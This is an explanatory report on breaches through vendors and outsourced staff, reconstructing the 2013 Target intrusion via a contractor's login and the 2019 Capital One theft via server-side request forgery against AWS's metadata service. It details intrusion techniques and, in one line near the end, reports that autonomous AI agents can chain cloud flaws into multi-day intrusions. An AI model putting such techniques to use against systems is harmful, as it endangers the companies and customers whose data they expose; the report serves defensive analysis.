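# Breaches through outsourced staff and vendors in the technology industry

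## Outside staff, vendors and the evidence about their breaches

Technology companies outsource much of their daily work. Call centres answer their customers, contractors run their networks and maintain their buildings, and hosting companies store their data. These firms need logins, data and sometimes authority over other people's accounts, and attackers have repeatedly broken into large companies by taking over this access.

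A client company is one that hires an outside firm and whose own systems or data are at risk, such as a bank that rents servers. A vendor is any outside firm that supplies a client company with goods, services or staff, whether it rents out servers or repairs air conditioning. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is asking for access, such as the password a repair firm uses to send invoices.

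### Why companies hand work to outside firms

Executives mostly say they outsource to get skills and save money. Deloitte's *Global Outsourcing Survey 2024* (2024) covered more than 500 business and technology leaders. Better access to talent was a main driver for 42 percent of them and lower spending for 34 percent, whereas four years earlier 70 percent had named cost. Some 65 percent outsourced help desks and support for staff computers, 72 percent data and analytics, 77 percent IT infrastructure, and 77 percent cybersecurity. Deloitte sells advice on outsourcing, so its enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. But the survey also found that 70 percent of respondents had taken some work back in-house over five years, with risk and security among the main drivers for 46 percent.

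Google gives similar reasons in *Our approach to working with suppliers and staffing partners around the world*, citing specialised services and short-term needs. Hellard's *Google worried about insider threats from temporary workers and contractors* quotes a spokesperson who said that Google keeps "core" jobs for employees and uses outsiders where it lacks the expertise or infrastructure, or needs temporary cover. Google calls these people its extended workforce, which is also the general term for anyone who works for a company without being its employee, including agency temps, self-employed contractors and vendors' staff. They can outnumber the employees. In the late 2010s the New York Times obtained an internal Google document that counted roughly 121,000 temps and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees. Truthdig's *Google’s Reliance on Temps and Contractors Creates Unfair ‘Caste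 System’* repeated the figures.

Some vendors take over a whole function. An outsourcer runs customer support or an IT help desk, for example a call centre that answers the phones for several software companies. A managed service provider (MSP) remotely administers many clients' computers and networks; a law firm with no IT department might hire one. An MSP lets an organisation support and expand its network without hiring more people or developing the skills itself, according to *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, a 2022 advisory from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

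### What access the work requires

A support agent usually has to look at a customer's account to answer a question about it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a *Sub-processor list* of the outside firms that process its business customers' data, which had 19 firms in June 2026. TaskUs does customer support and content moderation from the Philippines, and Accenture does both from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. OpenAI says that these firms' support staff get only the data a customer chooses to share in a support case, and that moderators get only samples of content its models have flagged.

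An IT help desk serves the client company's own employees. Its agents may see very little data, but they can reset passwords and replace lost devices used for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. This means they can let a stranger into an employee's account.

MSPs get the deepest access. CISA and its partner agencies noted that an MSP's work usually requires a trusted network connection and privileged accounts on the client's systems. The access can also run entirely through the cloud. *Trusted Relationship* (2018), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives the example of a company that uses Microsoft's office software. The company may grant a reseller delegated administrator rights, and an attacker who takes over the reseller's account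 can then administer the client's.

MITRE lists contractors for heating and ventilation, lifts and physical security in the same entry as IT contractors. These facilities contractors may need an account to monitor equipment remotely, or a badge that opens the machine room.

A cloud host keeps the client company's data on its own machines. The client normally decides who may log in and what each account may do, while the host's engineers learn how the platform works and which mistakes customers tend to make. OpenAI's list has six cloud infrastructure suppliers, plus Snowflake for data warehousing and Okta for user logins. A login service may hold few of a client's business records, but other systems rely on it to identify users. Vendors that clean, label or analyse data have either an account in the client's data store or their own copy of the data.

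AI developers also have to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model on rented servers. People who use a model in the ordinary way, by sending it questions, do not get its weights. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (June 2026) are contract terms for firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. They limit access to systems, models, configurations and credentials to what the work needs, and they bar a subcontractor's staff from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing.

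### Six routes in

Attackers have turned this access to their own use in at least six ways:

- An attacker steals the login that a client company gave to a vendor and signs in as the vendor, as at the retailer Target.
- A former employee of a provider uses knowledge of its platform to find and exploit a client's mistakes, as at the bank Capital One.
- An attacker takes control of the computer on which a vendor's support worker is doing the client's work, as in the compromise of Okta.
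- A criminal pays a support agent to copy customer records that the agent has permission to open.
- A caller poses as a locked-out employee and persuades the help desk to reset a password or register a new MFA device.
- An intruder breaks into an MSP and uses its administrative link to enter the networks of its clients.

The help-desk call is a form of social engineering, getting access by deceiving a person instead of breaking software. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, distinguishes phishing from pretexting. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for someone to click. In pretexting, the attacker invents a story and adjusts it as the victim responds, live on the phone or in a message thread. A company can teach its staff to check a sender's address to guard against phishing, but help-desk agents also need firm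 rules about when to refuse a request, because their job is to be helpful.

An insider is someone with authorised access, so the term covers agents who act from malice, take a bribe or fall for a trick. The official American definition, in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, is wider. It covers anyone who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, CISA has since expanded its guidance on hybrid and remote work because these arrangements change how much control an organisation has over access.

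A provider's former employee does not fit the insider category well. Such a person once had authorised access to the provider but may never have had any to the client, so whether they count as an insider depends on which company is meant. Verizon classes former employees as external attackers, independent contractors as internal, and vendors and outsourced IT support as "partners". Two people doing the same support job can therefore be classed differently because one is self-employed and the other works for an outsourcer.

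### Two questions for every case

Knowing which person, account or connection the attacker used, and how the attacker got hold of it, shows who had a chance to refuse or to notice. It can also lead to a firm that few of the victims had thought about, since one breach may run through several vendors. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers took access tokens from one supplier and used them to pull clients' data out of another.

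Attackers who get in through a ventilation contractor usually want something beyond what the contractor can see. They reach it by lateral movement, which means moving from the first system they enter to others on the same network, such as from a building-control computer to the payroll server. MITRE gives two reasons why this works. A client may intend a contractor's access to cover only the equipment under maintenance, even though that equipment shares a network with everything else. An existing connection may also get less scrutiny than a new one.

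The five-country advisory on MSPs also lists more mundane causes to avoid: provider accounts in the client's own administrator groups, one administrator password for several clients, and accounts that stay open after a contract ends. Staff turnover makes the last harder to prevent. Data Center Dynamics' *Underpaid and overworked* reports that agency workers at Google's data centres always lost their contracts after two years. Someone has to revoke access after each departure. OpenAI requires its subcontractors to do so within one business day, and to report the change within two hours if OpenAI or its customer manages the account.

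Written limits on access may not be followed in practice. Google states that its policies give the extended workforce what the job requires, "no more, no less", but outsiders cannot check this. There is some evidence that excess access persists. When Verizon examined the cloud systems of third-party firms, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months.

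A breach through a bribed support agent may involve no lateral movement. The agent uses fully authorized access to open records one after another, so the size of the breach depends on how many one person can open before somebody asks why.

### What each kind of source is good for

Official inquiries and criminal trials test facts best. Investigators can question a company and publish what they learn, although without its full cooperation they may have to rely on press reports. Prosecutors must prove their account beyond reasonable doubt while a defence lawyer challenges it. But governments investigate only a handful of breaches, usually enormous ones, and a trial needs a defendant whom the police can identify and arrest, which excludes many attackers abroad. A criminal court also decides only what the defendant did, so it may barely consider why an outsider could move freely around a client's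 network.

Companies hold the logs and can publish quickly, but they also choose the wording. OpenAI's contract terms show how much control a client may have. A subcontractor must report a security incident to OpenAI within 24 hours, and may not inform a customer, a regulator or anyone else unless OpenAI directs it or the law requires it. OpenAI also controls the timing, content and manner of any notice, subject to the law. Such a clause sensibly prevents the two firms from issuing contradictory notices, but it may leave the public with only the client's version of a vendor's failure. When both firms do publish, each has a motive to blame the other, so the points on which they agree deserve the most trust. Filings for investors carry more weight than blog posts because false statements in them can bring penalties, though they tend to contain little technical detail.

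A civil complaint contains allegations, which the plaintiff's lawyers often write before they have seen the defendant's internal documents. Many suits settle before anyone tests those allegations. When an American judge decides whether to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so a plaintiff can win that ruling without having proved them. Complaints are still useful because they sometimes contain names, dates and sums that no company would volunteer.

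Security firms and government agencies also investigate whole campaigns, following one group of attackers across many victims, so they can see patterns that no single victim could. But security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and they often withhold victims' names, which makes their accounts hard to check. Attackers' own claims are even less reliable, because extortionists gain by exaggerating. In a podcast episode on Verizon's 2026 report, the non-profit Center for Internet Security recommended "a healthy dose of distrust" toward attackers' claims about their victims.

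Verizon's breach statistics are the most cited, and the 2026 edition of its report covers more than 22,000 breaches from almost a hundred contributors. A breach is counted only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, a contributor or public source supplied the record, and the record met Verizon's quality rules. Verizon acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included and that ransomware may be overrepresented. Its percentages describe known breaches and can't be read as the chance that a particular company will suffer one.

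A third-party breach is one in which an outside firm's people, systems or software played a part, but sources differ on which cases they count. Verizon's third-party share, which rose from 30 to 48 percent in a year, includes breaches involving vendors with a connection into the client's network, vendors that host the client's data, and vendors whose software had a flaw that attackers exploited. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that Alex Pinto, who leads the research, explicitly said the previous edition counted such software flaws. A breach at a company that runs a faulty product on its own premises can therefore count even if no outside firm had a login there.

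Verizon's count of who carried out each breach has the opposite problem. Verizon records a partner as responsible only when the partner started the incident. If an attacker steals a vendor's password and uses it, Verizon classes the attacker as external, so the small number of "partner" breaches reveals little about how often attackers got in through vendors.

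## The 2013 Target breach as a Senate inquiry reconstructed it

In November 2013, attackers used a contractor's login to enter the network of Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States. The contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, was a small refrigeration, heating and air-conditioning firm in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania. Over the next month, the attackers took the details of about 40 million payment cards and up to 70 million customer records containing names, postal addresses, phone numbers or email addresses.

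The main official reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff wrote for its chairman, Jay Rockefeller. The staff pieced the attack together from press reports, malware analyses and Target's public statements, without examining Target's computers. They acknowledged that the complete story might not emerge until Target finished its own forensic work. Rockefeller was sponsoring a data-security bill at the time, so he had a reason to stress the company's failures. But the staff footnoted most of their claims, so readers can see which ones rest on anonymous sources.

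### One kill chain, two victims

The staff arranged the facts as an "intrusion kill chain", a framework that researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an attack into seven steps. The attacker studies a victim (reconnaissance), hides malware in something like a PDF (weaponisation), sends it (delivery), gets it to run (exploitation), secures lasting access (installation), controls the malware from outside (command and control) and finally steals or destroys data (actions on objectives). Because the attacker has to complete every step, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The framework is therefore good for finding missed chances to stop a breach, although almost any breach has many of these in hindsight.

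The kill chain fits the Target case imperfectly because the attackers broke into two companies, one after the other. *Inside a Targeted Point-of-Sale Data Breach* (Jarvis and Milletary, 2014), a malware analysis for the security firm Dell SecureWorks, pointed out that such an attack may involve several kill chains. The Senate staff used only one, in which the delivery step begins with an email to Fazio and ends with malware on Target's tills, and they wrote little about the difficult part in between.

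To reconstruct the weeks when the attackers were inside Target, the committee staff relied heavily on journalists and their unnamed sources. KrebsOnSecurity (2014), the reporter Brian Krebs's news site, first named Fazio, and a follow-up a week later described the emails (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014). The staff took the date of entry from The New York Times, though Krebs's sources had put it three days later. In *Written Testimony*, Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan (2014), confirmed the earlier date to the committee on the day the report came out.

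| Date | Event | Who supplied the date |
|---|---|---|
| By late September 2013 | Malware emails reach Fazio | Unnamed sources of KrebsOnSecurity |
| November 12 | Attackers enter Target's network | The New York Times, then Mulligan |
| November 15–28 | Attackers test card-reading malware on a few tills | Unnamed sources of KrebsOnSecurity |
| November 30 | Malware is on most tills; first alerts about a program for exporting data | KrebsOnSecurity; Bloomberg Businessweek |
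| December 2 | Stolen data starts to leave Target | Seculert, a security firm |
| December 12 | Justice Department warns Target | Mulligan |
| December 15 | Target finds the malware and removes most of it | Mulligan |
| December 19 | Target announces the theft of card data | Target |
| January 10, 2014 | Target announces the theft of personal records | Target |

### The emails and the login

The attackers probably did not single out Fazio at first. KrebsOnSecurity explained that attackers in campaigns like this one send malware to many addresses, then look through their victims for useful connections. Two of Krebs's sources identified the malware as Citadel, which steals passwords, but he could not confirm it.

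The Senate staff suggested that the attackers may also have studied Target's public supplier pages. Krebs had found a spreadsheet for refrigeration contractors there that contained an employee's username and the name of a system on Target's internal network, but he did not show that the attackers had read it. The staff were more confident that Fazio's defences were poor. According to Krebs's sources, the company's main protection was the free edition of a malware scanner, which ran only when someone started it and was not licensed for companies. Fazio maintained that its security fully complied with industry practice.

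Fazio, Target's HVAC vendor, said that it did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration, and that its data connection was only for electronic billing, contract submission and project management. The blogger Dissent (2014) posted the company's full statement in *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*. A common account of the breach mistakenly says that the attackers came in through remote controls for heating and cooling. The mistake dates from the first days of coverage, when the KrebsOnSecurity article that named Fazio quoted a security expert at a large retailer, who explained that vendors may need remote access to the systems that monitor store temperatures. SecurityWeek's *Target HVAC Contractor Says It Was Breached By Hackers* reported Fazio's denial, then quoted several security executives who discussed the breach as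 if the attackers had come in through heating systems.

Other evidence supports Fazio's account, though the company had an obvious interest in making its access sound limited. A former Target employee told Krebs that nearly all contractors used an external billing system called Ariba and a portal for projects and contracts. Mulligan said at the committee's hearing that Target had closed "the portal" that gave the attackers access (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). The exact entrance is still uncertain because KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later described the stolen login as one for a virtual private network (an encrypted connection into a company's systems), but none of these accounts describes the attackers entering through a thermostat.

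### The gap between the login and the tills

The Senate staff could not explain how the intruders got from an account for sending invoices to the cash registers. Their best lead was a theory that a former member of Target's security team had given KrebsOnSecurity and called speculation. In this theory, Target's administrators probably maintained the billing system with their ordinary accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory of users and passwords. If so, the billing system's server had some connection to the rest of the corporate network, and an intruder who controlled the server could have used it.

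Jarvis and Milletary found that the malware logged in to a server inside Target under an account name that seemed to belong to an IT management product from BMC Software. They suggested that the attackers had taken over this account, which normally has restricted rights, to move around the network. Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers got the password.

Mulligan testified that the intruders used "higher-level credentials" to reach the tills and that Target was still investigating how. When Rockefeller pressed him, he said he did not have the answer. Investigators for 47 states and the District of Columbia later found that the attackers used the vendor's login to reach a "gateway server" and from there exploited weaknesses in Target's system. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017) summarises their findings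 but does not specify the weaknesses.

### Card data, alerts and the way out

During each purchase, a till briefly held the data from the card's magnetic stripe unencrypted in its memory before sending it on for payment. The malware on the tills searched that memory for anything that looked like card data, saved what it found and periodically passed it to a server inside Target. A second program then sent the collected files to the internet. Jarvis and Milletary analysed samples of both programs, so the evidence for this stage is much better than for the previous one.

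The Senate staff relied on that analysis but did not always follow it. They described the card-reading malware as a tailored version of BlackPOS, a program sold in criminal forums. Jarvis and Milletary had found no credible evidence of this and thought it more likely that the attackers had adapted the source code of an older tool. The staff also listed installation times for five versions of the export program, but Jarvis and Milletary's times are when the files were compiled, which may have been earlier.

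Target's security software detected the export program before the theft was complete. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, whose reporting the Senate staff used, a FireEye product raised urgent alerts on November 30 and again on December 2. Target had not allowed it to delete malware automatically. Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) reports that the magazine interviewed more than ten former employees who knew Target's security operation and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack.

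Businessweek wrote that these alerts came before any card data had left the network. The first ones clearly did, but the later ones came on the day that Seculert says the transfers began. The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) that the attack was preventable and that Target had botched its response.

Target's staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity, so they did not entirely ignore the warnings. Mulligan said that Target's systems logged more than a billion events a day, that software narrowed these to a few hundred for human review, and that reviewers opened dozens of cases daily. The Senate staff conceded that the FireEye alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", and that an employee used to false alarms might have dismissed it. But a staffed security centre can manage a few hundred events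 a day, and two different products had flagged the same server within days. Mulligan also told the hearing that Target's security teams reported to several different executives, which is unlikely to have helped.

The attackers exported data only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the day's normal traffic. Over two weeks they collected 11 gigabytes through a server in Russia. The Senate staff thought an upload to Russia should have looked suspicious. But Krebs's sources also described hacked computers in Miami and Brazil that held stolen data, so a block on Russian addresses might have missed some of it. The staff's other suggestion was to let Target's machines send files only to a list of approved outside servers, which would have blocked uploads to all of these destinations.

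The 40 million cards are those that customers used in American stores between November 27 and December 18. The last three days are probably included because about 25 tills were disconnected when Target cleaned the others. Mulligan (2014) said in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan* that the company disabled the malware on those tills on December 18, and that it believed the same attacker took the 70 million personal records. The Senate staff could not tell how the attacker took those records, but the states later found that the attackers had got into a customer service database. The states put the totals at more than 41 million card accounts and contact details for more than 60 million customers.

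The staff and many journalists added the two original figures and wrote of as many as 110 million victims, which is too high. Mulligan said in his written testimony that at least 12 million people were in both groups, which leaves at most 98 million.

### What Verizon's testers found inside

Target hired consultants from Verizon to attack its network from December 21, 2013 to March 1, 2014, starting six days after it found the malware. It commissioned the work because it expected banks to sue, and it did not publish the results. KrebsOnSecurity obtained the report and described it in September 2015. Target would not confirm or deny that the documents were genuine.

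The consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the cash registers. In one test they took over a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate with cash registers in another. They also found a file of working logins on several servers, database servers with weak administrator passwords, and web servers that still used the default one. These weaknesses let them become domain administrators, with control over accounts and machines across the network. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of 547,470 passwords, or 86 percent. Target had a good program for scanning its systems for flaws, but it fixed those it found late or not at all.

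Target looked much stronger from the outside. In a separate test in February 2014, the consultants tried to break in from the internet and could not get control of a single machine. Target had tightened its defences by then, so the network may have been easier to break into the previous November. Still, the result suggests why a contractor's login would have been useful to the attackers.

### A weak vendor or an open network

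At the hearing, Rockefeller asked Mulligan whether poor security at a vendor had been a factor in the attack, and Mulligan said yes. Better security at Fazio might well have prevented the theft of its login. But it would have done little to protect Target, because attackers who failed at Fazio could have tried one of the many other contractors that used the same billing system. A former manager of Target's vendors told KrebsOnSecurity that only vendors with direct access to confidential information had to use MFA.

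The rival explanation is that Target's network lacked segmentation, so an intruder who got in anywhere could reach the cash registers. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, usually with firewalls, so that a billing server cannot connect to a cash register. Mulligan told the hearing that, as he understood it, Target did have proper segmentation. As evidence, he cited the company's compliance with the card industry's security standard, which an outside assessor, Trustwave, had certified on September 20, 2013.

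The certificate is weak evidence. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had told KrebsOnSecurity that the standard did not require separate networks for payments and other business. The Verizon consultants tried to reach the tills and found nothing to stop them. Experts had already told The New York Times that Target's system was "remarkably open", and the company's later settlement with the states required it to segment its card systems from the rest of the network.

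Krebs describes Verizon's test attacks from Target's core network but none that began with a vendor's billing login, so the test cannot show how the intruders got from that login to the core network. It does show that they faced few barriers to the tills once they were there. The open network is therefore the better explanation for the size of the theft. In a properly divided network, the same stolen login might have exposed only some invoices and project files.

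Litan partly defended Target, saying that if it believed its payment network was isolated, it had less reason to demand MFA from every vendor. The same belief may explain how Target decided which vendors to check. Mulligan said that Target rated vendors by risk, reviewed the high-risk ones periodically and the medium-risk ones less often, and did not evaluate the low-risk ones. A refrigeration firm that logged in to send bills would presumably have been rated low-risk.

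## The 2019 Capital One breach as the criminal case recorded it

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle, copied the personal details of about 100 million Americans from storage that the bank Capital One rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-hosting business. The court documents do not mention a vendor's login like the one attackers stole in the Target case. The breach looked like an inside job at a vendor because news reports introduced Thompson, who had worked for AWS until 2016, as a former Amazon engineer.

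The evidence is much firmer than for Target because the FBI caught Thompson and a jury convicted her. The earliest document is a sworn statement in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* by FBI agent Martini (2019), who took much of his timeline from logs and screenshots that Capital One gave him. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* contains the fullest later account, by appeal judges Forrest and Sung (2025), who wrote the majority opinion and the dissent when prosecutors challenged her sentence. They disagreed about her state of mind and her punishment, but not about how she got in.

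### From a firewall to the stored files

A web application firewall is a program that filters the requests a website receives from the internet. The one Capital One ran on a server it rented from AWS was misconfigured. Thompson found it with a tool she had built, which scanned millions of public AWS addresses for servers with this kind of mistake.

Capital One's firewall was misconfigured, so it could forward a visitor's requests to places that no visitor should reach, as well as to the website behind it. In a technique called server-side request forgery, an outsider writes a request but the server sends it, so it seems to come from inside. Krebs on Security (2019) described the technique as well known.

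Thompson used it to reach the metadata service, which AWS provides on every rented server. Programs on a server need credentials to use other AWS products, such as file storage. The metadata service gives them temporary credentials, because a permanent password in a program's code can easily leak. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that only software on the server can contact this service. In early 2019 the service required no further proof, so it treated the forwarded request like any other local one and returned the credentials, which the firewall passed to Thompson.

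Temporary credentials belong to a "role", an account for a machine, and the role's permissions determine what they can open. Capital One had allowed the firewall's role to list the bank's storage folders and read their files, although a firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. Krebs on Security wrote that the bank had done this "for whatever reason", and the court documents do not give one. Thompson obtained a list of more than 700 folders and copied data to a server at her home from the folders that the role could read.

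The attackers at Target had to find a path from a billing account to the cash registers, whereas the firewall's permissions already gave Thompson access to the data. Segmenting the bank's internal network might not have stopped her. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) notes that stolen cloud credentials normally work from anywhere on the internet. A client company can restrict them to networks it trusts, but Datadog, which sells cloud security products, found that only 55 percent of the AWS customers it studied had any such restriction.

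Capital One had encrypted some of the most sensitive fields or replaced them with substitute codes. This probably explains why Thompson got less than one percent of the Social Security numbers. Names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories were readable.

### The number of victims

Capital One says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications submitted by people and small businesses between 2005 and early 2019. Martini's complaint listed about 120,000 American Social Security numbers, but Capital One later raised this to 140,000 and found 4,700 more in January 2021. The thief also took about a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers.

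Capital One was one of many victims. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency* names Michigan State University as another and mentions more than two dozen others. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes seven of them by type, including a state agency and a foreign telecoms group. Some were vendors themselves, including one that sold call-centre software, one that sold data protection, and one that supplied learning technology to universities. The indictment does not specify whether their clients' data was among the stolen files.

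According to the appeal court, Thompson took credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30. The court said she downloaded data if the credentials permitted it. Tighter permissions may therefore have protected some of the others, although she may have had no interest in their files.

She also used some victims' accounts to create new servers and mine cryptocurrency. Mining takes a lot of computing power, which the victims paid for while she kept the coins. According to the indictment, the mining began by March 10, 2019, and continued until at least August 5, a week after her arrest, presumably because the programs were still running.

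### The messages that exposed the theft

Thompson hid her location with a virtual private network and Tor, a system that passes internet traffic through several relays. But she kept a file of her commands on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, at an address that contained her full name. The file, dated April 21, also listed Capital One's folders. Her GitHub profile led to her résumé.

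On June 18 she sent private Twitter messages about the theft to Kat Valentine, a cybersecurity professional she did not know. She compared what she was doing to strapping on a bomb vest and wrote that she wanted to distribute the data. A week later she listed stolen files in a group chat. When another user told her not to go to jail, she replied by naming the tools she was using to stay anonymous. Martini read her reply as a description of her method.

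Capital One keeps an email address for outsiders to report security flaws. On July 17 it received a short message there with a link to the GitHub file. The appeals court identifies Valentine as the person who reported the breach. The bank tested the commands in the file and found that they still worked, so anyone who came across the page could have used them to enter the bank's storage. This exposure may have lasted almost three months. Capital One confirmed the theft on July 19, and the FBI searched Thompson's house and arrested her on July 29.

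The Los Angeles Times (2019) quoted a statement in which Capital One credited its use of the cloud for how quickly it diagnosed and fixed the problem. Two days was fast, but Thompson had begun copying the data on March 22, 117 days before the email, and the bank's own logs had recorded it. They showed connections from Tor relays and the firewall's role listing storage folders, which it did not normally do. An automatic alert for either event might have revealed the theft in March.

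### Whether Thompson was an insider

Thompson had been a systems engineer on S3, the AWS storage service that held Capital One's files. The court record does not show that she used any access left over from her job at Amazon. She began the attacks more than two years after she left, and scanned public addresses from outside. Neither the complaint nor the appeal ruling mentions an old password or help from a former colleague. Capital One calls her an "outside individual".

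Prosecutors also treated her as an outsider. They charged her with accessing computers "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The law has a different phrase, "exceeds authorized access", for people who have some permission and go beyond it.

Her lawyers argued before the trial that she had done neither. According to a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2022), they said her scanner merely detected misconfigured websites and used the credentials that were available. Judge Robert Lasnik rejected this argument in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), and the jury later convicted her on most of these charges. On the wire fraud charge, prosecutors made the related argument that each command to copy data falsely implied that a user with permission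 had sent it.

Thompson's old job may well have made the attack easier, but a skilled stranger could probably have carried it out. An engineer who had worked on S3 would probably know how storage and credentials fit together, and might guess which mistakes customers make. Little of this was secret, though. A researcher had given a prominent public demonstration of request forgery against AWS in 2014, according to a letter from two senators that CIO Dive summarised. The court documents do not trace Thompson's technique to anything she learned at work.

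Under CISA's broad definition, she could count as a former insider of Amazon, but not of Capital One. Verizon would class her as an external attacker. The incident still fits the broad meaning of a third-party breach, because Amazon hosted the data and its metadata service supplied the credentials. It is most accurately described as an outside attack on Capital One's badly configured cloud account by someone who happened to know the provider's platform.

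Promptly closing a departing employee's accounts is sensible, but it would have made no difference here because Thompson did not need those accounts. A client company cannot control who leaves its cloud host or what they remember, so it has to assume that some strangers understand the platform as well as its own engineers do, and limit what each machine's role can read.

### Whether AWS's default design shared the fault

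Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, they argue that Amazon knew or should have known about the weakness and "shares some responsibility for the theft". They wrote in their letter that Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against request forgery, that AWS did not, and that a researcher had warned AWS in August 2018. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* supports the comparison, finding that Google and Microsoft enforced such protection by default, while AWS customers had historically needed to enforce it on each server.

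Amazon replied that Capital One had made the mistake. A spokesperson said in a statement that AWS "was not compromised in any way and functioned as designed", according to CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions. Capital One agreed that this type of vulnerability was not specific to the cloud. An Amazon spokesperson also argued, in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, that request forgery was only one of many steps Thompson took once inside, and that other methods would have worked as well.

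The first reply does not address the senators' objection, which was to the design itself. The second is hard to reconcile with the complaint, because the first of the three commands in Thompson's file obtained the credentials and the other two depended on it. She might have found another way in, but Martini's complaint does not describe one.

AWS changed the design of the metadata service in November 2019. In the new version, a program must first get a secret token, using a kind of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely forward, and then present the token each time it asks for credentials. AWS expected this to block access through open firewalls "in the vast majority of cases". But it also maintained that the old version was "fully secure", and it left both versions on by default so that customers' older software would keep working. Customers who kept the default settings were therefore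 still exposed to Thompson's method.

Datadog's *State of AWS Security* found that 93 percent of AWS servers did not enforce the new version of the Instance Metadata Service, IMDSv2. In *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), AWS said that new types of server would use only IMDSv2 by default from mid-2024, almost five years after its launch. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025) reported that half of servers enforced it, with older servers less likely to do so. Both figures come from Datadog's customers, who may be more careful about security than most. They suggest that the default mattered a great deal, because few customers turned on the protection when it was optional.

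Google's and Microsoft's protection might not have stopped Thompson, which is a better argument for Amazon than the ones its spokespeople made. Both rivals required every request to their metadata services to carry a fixed label, called a header. AWS noted in its 2019 post that firewalls usually pass on whatever headers a visitor sends. If Capital One's firewall did so, Thompson could have added the header herself.

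The number of victims can support blaming either AWS or its customers. Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations in the same way, which suggests that the platform made the mistake too easy to make. But she scanned millions of addresses to find them, so most AWS customers seem to have avoided it.

The jury did not have to settle any of this. The bank regulator that fined Capital One blamed the bank's own risk management (Fortune, 2020). That seems right about the size of the theft, because Capital One chose what the firewall's role could read. But AWS also deserves some of the blame, though less, because its default turned a firewall mistake into a way to steal credentials, and AWS could have changed that default for everyone at once. The weakness has persisted since the case. Datadog's 2026 study lists exposed metadata and overly broad credentials among the ordinary flaws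 that autonomous AI agents can now combine into intrusions lasting several days.

### The sentence, the appeal and the resentencing

After a seven-day trial in June 2022, the jury found Thompson guilty of wire fraud, five counts of unauthorised access and one of damaging a protected computer. It acquitted her of access device fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*.

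US federal judges start from an advisory sentencing range, which in fraud cases depends heavily on the money lost. Lasnik calculated Thompson's range as 168 to 210 months. Prosecutors asked for 84 months, and the court's probation office recommended 24 but also offered an alternative without further prison. In October 2022 Lasnik chose the alternative and sentenced her to time served, about 100 days, and five years of probation, three of them in home detention. He said that prison would be especially hard on her because of her mental health and because she is transgender. He later ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution.

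Nick Brown, the chief federal prosecutor in Seattle, said the hacker's sentence was "not what justice looks like". His office put the damage at more than $250 million, but the appeals court used a figure of at least $40 million.

On March 17, 2025, the appeal court threw out the sentence by two votes to one. Judge Danielle Forrest wrote that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and too little to deterrence. The majority also rejected his view that remorse had tormented her. She had bragged about the thefts, urged others to hack vulnerable accounts and researched ways to profit from the data, though she never sold it. While awaiting trial, she withdrew about $40,000 of the cryptocurrency she had mined on victims' accounts. The average sentence for federal theft, property destruction and fraud offences in 2022 was 23 months, and most of those cases involved far smaller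 losses.

Judge Jennifer Sung dissented. She argued that the majority had taken some of Lasnik's remarks out of context and replaced his judgment with its own, although appeal judges are supposed to defer to the judge who saw the evidence. On the question of remorse, she cited the messages to Valentine that had exposed the theft, in which Thompson wrote that she did not care whether the outcome was jail or death. Sung thought the messages showed a person in distress, while the majority read them as threats and boasts.

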